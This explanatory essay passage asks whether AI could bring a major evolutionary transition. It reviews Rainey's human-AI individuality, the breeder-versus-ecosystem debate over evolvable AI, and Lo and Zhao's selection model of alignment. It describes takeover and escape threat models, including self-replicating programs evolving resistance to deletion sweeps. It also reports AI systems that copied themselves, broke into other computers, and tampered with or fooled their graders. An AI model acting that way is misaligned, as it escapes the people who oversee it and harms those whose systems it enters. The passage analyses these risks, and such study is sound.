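| Case | How complete is the control? | Could people copy it? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes and brains | Strong over what people enjoy, weak over how many children they have | Partly, but the drives may have different effects in new conditions | Motives |
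| Steering and learning subsystems | Strong, though people can resist their drives or alter them with drugs | Perhaps, if the machine can't exploit or edit its rewards | Motives, reinforced by dependence on a shared body |
| Babies and parents | Limited to basic needs, and temporary | Nobody yet knows how | Motives |
| Parasites and hosts | One or two actions | Yes, with hidden triggers, until the machine finds them | Power, over a very narrow range |
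| Principals and agents | Moderate, with serious failures | Yes, while independent experts can judge the work | Comparable abilities, backed by the power of law |
| Gorillas and humans | None | Not applicable | None of the four |

Control through motives has the most precedents, but evolution produced all of them, discarding enormous numbers of failures in the process. No case rests on dependence alone. Principal-agent arrangements are the only ones people created deliberately. They let a person who knows little control an expert because society contains many other experts, so they offer little evidence about what would happen if no human could judge the agent's work.

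## Is artificial intelligence another major evolutionary transition?

AI might bring about either kind of major evolutionary transition. People and machines could become parts of a new, larger individual, or machines could start their own line of descent, with a new system of inheritance, and eventually stop depending on people.

### Machines that need people to reproduce

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would one day rule over people. He expected them to be kind because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals" (quoted in Lo and Zhao, 2026, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*). Butler thought machines would always need people to build more machines.

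His comparison is less reassuring than his conclusion suggests. People depend on chickens, and more than 20 billion are alive today, but people decide which ones breed and when they die. Butler wasn't reassured either, and ended his letter by calling for war to the death against machines.

In 1991 the physicist Doyne Farmer and Aletta Belin made a similar argument about artificial life, meaning artificial systems that reproduce and evolve. According to Lo and Zhao's summary of the essay, Farmer and Belin thought early forms would depend on people to reproduce, in a kind of symbiosis. These forms could then give way to autonomous systems that modified themselves and evolved beyond human control. Farmer and Belin wanted people to begin shaping this evolution early, while they still could.

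At about the same time, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which short programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts that shorter programs spread first because they copied themselves faster. Then parasites appeared, which needed other programs to reproduce, followed by parasites of the parasites and programs with a kind of immunity. Some programs eventually cooperated. Ray had designed none of this and had set no goal for the programs, so whatever got copied became common.

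### A person and a machine as one evolving unit

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, thinks that people and AI could come to evolve as a unit. Natural selection can act on pairs of people and machines only if the pairs differ from one another, they produce new pairs that resemble them, and their differences affect how many new pairs they produce.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that such a transition wouldn't require anyone to put AI into human DNA. A government could make everyone carry an AI device and require parents to copy the contents of theirs onto a new device for each child. Children would then inherit both genes and algorithms from their parents.

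In Rainey's scheme, an outside rule makes the pairs reproduce together until they evolve to do so without it. He calls such a rule a scaffold, and his laboratory tested the idea on bacteria. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put equal amounts of two strains, which differed only in whether they glowed red or green, into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded the communities in 30 wells and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones, from samples of about 100 cells.

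When the experimenters chose the 30 communities at random, the green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds because it grew faster. When they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow, which is an equal mixture of red and green, both strains survived. A rule about which groups may reproduce can therefore override competition within the groups. Rainey also expects partners to evolve ways of keeping the mixture stable themselves, so that nobody would need to enforce the rule. He bases this on mathematical models, since the experiment did not demonstrate it.

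People and their AI systems meet only some of the conditions so far:

| Condition for the pair | Present state |
|---|---|
| Variation | Partly met. People's histories with AI differ, but huge numbers of people use the same few models |
| Reproduction | Not met. Children are born without a copy of their parents' AI |
| Inheritance | Weak. Some children get a parent's old phone, apps or subscriptions |
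| Effect on the number of descendants | Plausible, since apps already influence health and the choice of partners |

A government could quickly pass the law Rainey describes, but its evolutionary effects would be slow. Suppose that 1 per cent of families have an inherited AI that leads them to raise 10 per cent more children than other families. These families would need about 48 generations, or at least 1,200 years, to make up half the population. Developers replace their models every few months, so the AI would change beyond recognition long before selection had much effect on the humans. Carmel and colleagues, who introduced the journal issue containing Rainey's paper, classed such scenarios as more speculative than the rest of the issue.

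In 2025 Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg focused more on the dependence on AI that is already growing. They point out that AI already shapes what people see, choose and believe (Complexity Digest, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). They suggest that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual" (quoted in Santa Fe Institute, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025). People would then be components of something that AI coordinates. Rainey and Hochberg don't claim to know whether this would be good for people, and they want researchers to study past transitions so that people can steer this one.

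Biologists usually explain a major evolutionary transition as a union of things that were already separate, whereas people made AI themselves. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks what can happen to parts that a lineage produces from within. Most stay under the lineage's control, as a duplicated gene does when it remains part of the cell. A few escape and evolve separately, as contagious cancers have done in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. In laboratory populations of microbes, mutant cells that at first exploited a simple group have become its means of reproduction.

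AI might remain a permanent infrastructure that never reproduces but affects which people do well, form independent lineages that enter partnerships with people, or be passed from parents to their children. Rainey also considers companies, which compete but don't normally have offspring. If an AI system stored all of a company's routines, records and training methods, the owners could copy the system and recruit new staff to produce a second company much like the first. Competition would then favour the companies that copied themselves best, and they would tend to keep employees who followed the system's instructions.

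The company example is more convincing than the inherited device because its generations don't depend on children growing up. If companies could open copies of themselves every month, 48 generations would take four years. But the staff would be recruits, free to leave and to have children as they liked, so they would not be parts of a new individual in the biological sense. They could still lose most of their influence, much as people would in the automated economies that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

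Rainey warns that people would not keep their position just because they created AI. If selection came to act on people and AI together, it would favour whichever part best coordinated the whole, regardless of its origin. People might end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

### Machines that evolve on their own

Eörs Szathmáry, who wrote the 1995 book on major transitions with John Maynard Smith, fears something closer to replacement. In April 2026 he, the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI", AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from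 an open environment and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in the ecosystem scenario because these have appeared even in very simple digital worlds.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that machines could become dangerous before they match human intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Machines and people also use some of the same resources, so a program that copied itself efficiently enough would eventually take what people need to live.

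Their most important argument is that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it. Suppose a million copies of a self-replicating program are running, and security teams delete 99.9 per cent of them in a sweep. A hundred have a trait that gives each an even chance of surviving. After the sweep, about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 resistant ones remain. If they multiply back to a million and the teams repeat the sweep, about 96 per cent of the survivors will be resistant. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way.

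AI could also evolve faster than bacteria, because a program can pass on what it has learned and improve by design without waiting for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that a language model might work out which abilities it needed in order to spread, then find and incorporate the code for them, much as bacteria pick up useful genes from other species.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore say that people must keep absolute and complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Otherwise, Szathmáry warns, evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans". That outcome would be a transition only in the sense that a new system of inheritance had appeared, since people would not have become parts of a larger individual. It would resemble Cairns-Smith's genetic takeover more than the origin of the mitochondrion.

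### Domesticated or feral

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems already meet the basic conditions for natural selection, because they vary, pass on their features and spread at different rates. In his view, the danger comes from many AI agents competing with one another, and people could end up as a second-class species.

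The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that these conditions also hold on a farm, where selection has produced docile animals. They compare AI development to domestication. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry explains that an animal is domesticated if people decide which individuals mate, and feral if it has escaped and chooses its own mates again. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Breeders don't let dogs that attack people have puppies, and AI companies retrain or drop models that behave badly. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent machines could be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without supervision.

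Müller, Steels and Szathmáry don't find the comparison with domestication reassuring. Breeders chose cows for their milk and sheep for their wool, and neither trait made the animals harder to control. Developers choose AI systems for intelligence, which is the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have grown stronger for decades without becoming any harder to control. That is true, but skill at chess is useless outside the game, whereas the skill at finding software flaws that companies look for in an agent could also help it escape.

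They also disagree about what happens when nobody is in overall charge. Anyone can copy and alter an AI model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are free to download. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry points out that medieval dog breeds and crops also came from many people making separate choices. If one user breeds a model to keep people looking at a screen and another breeds it for crime, the harm comes from what those users want, just as the harm from an addictive cigarette comes from the company that designed it.

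The debate moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, when the journal published a commentary by Boudry and a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, and such tests may miss rare disasters. For example, if a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They accept that none of this is evolution yet, but think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

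In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He adds that deception in nature benefits the deceiver's genes, whereas a language model gains no descendants by producing a deceptive sentence. If anything, the company will train the habit out of the next version. But the company will do so only if it notices the deception, and testers who are fooled may choose the deceptive model over an honest one.

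Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Both sides agree that evolution without human control would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about who controls the reproduction of AI systems now, and whether people will still control it when the systems are more capable. These questions are difficult partly because controlling reproduction involves several powers, which don't always belong to the same people.

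| Case | Who makes the copies? | What decides which versions spread? | Could someone delete them all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept on its developer's computers | The developer | The developer, influenced by customers and regulators | Yes |
| Model with downloadable weights | Anyone | The preferences of many separate users | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, an experiment in which coding agents rewrite themselves | The system itself | Coding tests that researchers chose | Yes |
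| Tierra | The programs | Competition for memory and processor time | Yes, by switching off the computer |
| Feral agent (hypothetical) | The agent | Whatever survives | Probably not |

Downloadable models fall between Boudry's position and that of his critics. People still choose which versions spread, as he says, but nobody can recall a bad one. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecology until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose that regulators assess how far the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as what the model can do.

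Boudry also doubts that feral AI would be the end of the world, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and defenders usually catch up with computer viruses. But a parasitic fungus that people spread around the world has probably driven about 90 amphibian species to extinction, and Boudry himself mentions the large animals that early humans wiped out by hunting. He expects obedient AI systems to hunt down the feral ones, but that would work only while people still controlled the better machines.

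### Alignment as insurance against shared failures

The economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao put Butler's conjecture into mathematical form in November 2026. Their model asks when selection would favour machines that benefit people, even though helping people uses up resources that a machine could spend on copying itself. It makes these assumptions:

1. An AI lineage consists of many instances that share the same weights and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, a share f of them does "aligned" work that benefits people. The rest are "self-directed" and work only to multiply.
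2. Aligned work costs an instance a fraction c of the new copies it could otherwise have financed.
3. In each cycle there is a probability p of a shock, such as a failure of the shared infrastructure, which hits the whole lineage at once.
4. After a shock, people restore each aligned instance with probability s and each self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help.
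5. The lineage can also restore itself to some extent. H is the restoring capacity that people provide, and A is the lineage's own.

Growth compounds from one cycle to the next, so a lineage that doubles for decades and then loses everything ends up with nothing. Selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth:

G(f) = p log[(1 − s)H + A + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cf)]

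Here m is the number of copies that a self-directed instance produces in a normal cycle. As f increases, the expression for a shock rises because people help aligned instances more, and the expression for a normal cycle falls because alignment reduces the number of copies an instance produces.

Suppose shocks come once in 50 cycles (p = 0.02), alignment reduces an instance's copies by a tenth (c = 0.1), people never make mistakes, and the lineage can't restore itself. After 49 normal cycles and one shock, the lineage's size is proportional to f(1 − 0.1f)⁴⁹. The comparison below gives sizes relative to the most successful lineage, which is set at 100.

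| Aligned share of the lineage | Relative size after 50 cycles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 82 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 30% | 91 |
| 100% | 8 |

The wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the shock destroys it, while the wholly aligned one survives intact but grows too slowly beforehand to win. The most successful lineage has 20 per cent of its instances do aligned work, as a sort of insurance against the shock. None of the instances has to care about people or understand why the arrangement helps the lineage.

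In general, the share that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + A/H)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. With the same p and c as before, the shares are:

| People's targeting accuracy (s) | Lineage can't restore itself | Own capacity is 10% of people's | Own capacity is 20% of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0% |
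| 90% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alignment disappears when people's accuracy falls to about 85.5 per cent, even if the machines cannot repair themselves at all. It also disappears when the machines' capacity to repair themselves reaches about 20.4 per cent of people's capacity to repair them, even if people never make a mistake. So machines would stop benefiting people while still relying on them for most repairs.

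Dependence alone is therefore not enough to support Butler's conclusion. If aligned machines make people richer, and people then look after all machines equally well, selfish machines get the same care without helping. People have to give more to the machines that help them. If they also reward aligned machines in normal times, and the reward makes up for the copies those machines lose by helping, selection favours complete alignment. With a targeting accuracy of 95 per cent, the reward would have to be worth at least 11 per cent of an instance's normal output of copies.

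These results also depend on instances acting independently. Lo and Zhao show that if all of a lineage's instances acted alike in each cycle, a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour would no longer be best. In the worked case, with perfect targeting, the lineage would do best wholly aligned if its own restoring capacity were below about 0.6 per cent of people's, and wholly self-directed if it were above that. Copies of one program may well coordinate, so a small gain in their own restoring capacity could switch the best strategy from wholly aligned to wholly self-directed.

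### How the machines' dependence could fade

AI lineages could reduce their dependence on people by investing in their own repairs. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours whichever provides more restoration per unit of resources, helping people or self-repair. With a targeting accuracy of 95 per cent and a cost of alignment of 10 per cent, each unit spent on helping people yields nine units of extra restoration, if people's capacity counts as one unit. If a unit spent on self-repair yields less than nine, the lineage keeps helping people. Once it yields more, selection favours dropping alignment altogether. The change is abrupt, so people would have little warning of it, even from a long record of good behaviour.

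Machines can also become less dependent on people as they multiply, without any new technology. Suppose a fixed number of engineers must look after a growing number of instances, and each instance's own capacity starts at 2 per cent of what people can offer it. When there are about ten times as many instances, each gets about a tenth as much human help, so the ratio passes 20 per cent and alignment is no longer advantageous. Lo and Zhao point out that some repairs, such as a software patch, serve every copy at once and so don't become scarce in this way.

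People may stop doing their part too. Finding out which machines are really helpful takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit. If the people who make that effort gain nothing extra, those who don't bother do better and careful targeting dies out. If they do gain something extra, targeting can last, but only once enough people take part to make machines respond. The model crudely treats carefulness as inherited. Governments could address the problem more directly by paying inspectors out of taxes rather than waiting for natural selection.

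Even if some alignment survives, it may be too little to sustain people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned work raises human population growth, that self-directed work lowers it, and that both effects grow as the ratio of machines to people rises. If the two kinds of work are equally powerful and their effects can grow without limit, people need at least half of machine activity to be aligned. In the case above, where machines have 10 per cent of people's restoring capacity, selection favours aligning only 10.2 per cent of it. If such machines could outgrow the human population without human help, that population would shrink towards zero.

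Human numbers and alignment can reinforce each other. A growing human population can restore more machines, which makes alignment more valuable, while a shrinking one restores fewer. In 52 per cent of Lo and Zhao's 1,000 simulations, which differed only in the timing of shocks, people came out ahead within ten human generations. The model partly supports Butler, because machines that couldn't restore themselves at all could never wipe people out. Every decline in the human population would leave the machines more exposed to the next shock.

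The model also shows that when people judge machines imperfectly, severe penalties can favour machines that only appear aligned or that evade control. Alignment can also wear away after people stop enforcing it. If alignment reduces the number of copies a machine makes by 5 per cent per cycle, and a human generation spans 50 cycles, then without targeted help the ratio of fully aligned machines to self-directed ones would fall to about 8 per cent of its initial value in one generation.

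Nobody has measured the quantities in these equations, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. In the model, people also count as doing well if their population grows. Butler's well-kept livestock would meet that standard, so coexistence in this sense isn't control as Chin and colleagues define it. The argument that machines must gain individually from helping people is more secure than any of the numbers, because it holds whenever all machines share the benefits of human goodwill.

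### How far past transitions are evidence

Rainey and Szathmáry both reason partly from the history of life, but that history contains few transitions. Only three appear on every list that Herron compared. If the older units had an even chance of keeping control in each transition, they would still lose it in all three one time in eight. Multicellular bodies evolved many times, which adds cases, but bodies and colonies usually form from close relatives. Mergers of unrelated partners, such as those that produced mitochondria and plastids, are better precedents for people and machines.

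The record is also biased towards survivors. If a new level of organisation destroyed its own parts, it probably died with them and left no trace, so biologists may overestimate how often the parts survive. Partnerships that broke up harmlessly are also hard to find, so permanent loss of independence looks more common than it is. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

The theory also does not predict that another transition is due. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) reports that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought the past transitions could easily not have happened, and that there may be no more. The pattern of earlier transitions therefore adds little to Szathmáry's warning about AI, which has to rest on what AI systems can do.

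People, unlike natural selection, can try an arrangement with AI on a small scale and end it if it goes badly, which is a good reason to expect a different outcome from those in biology. But companies in close competition may adopt whatever works best this year without considering where it leads, and to that extent they behave much as natural selection does. The biological record is therefore a better guide to AI that anyone can copy and that can't be recalled than to AI whose developers still decide which versions to keep.
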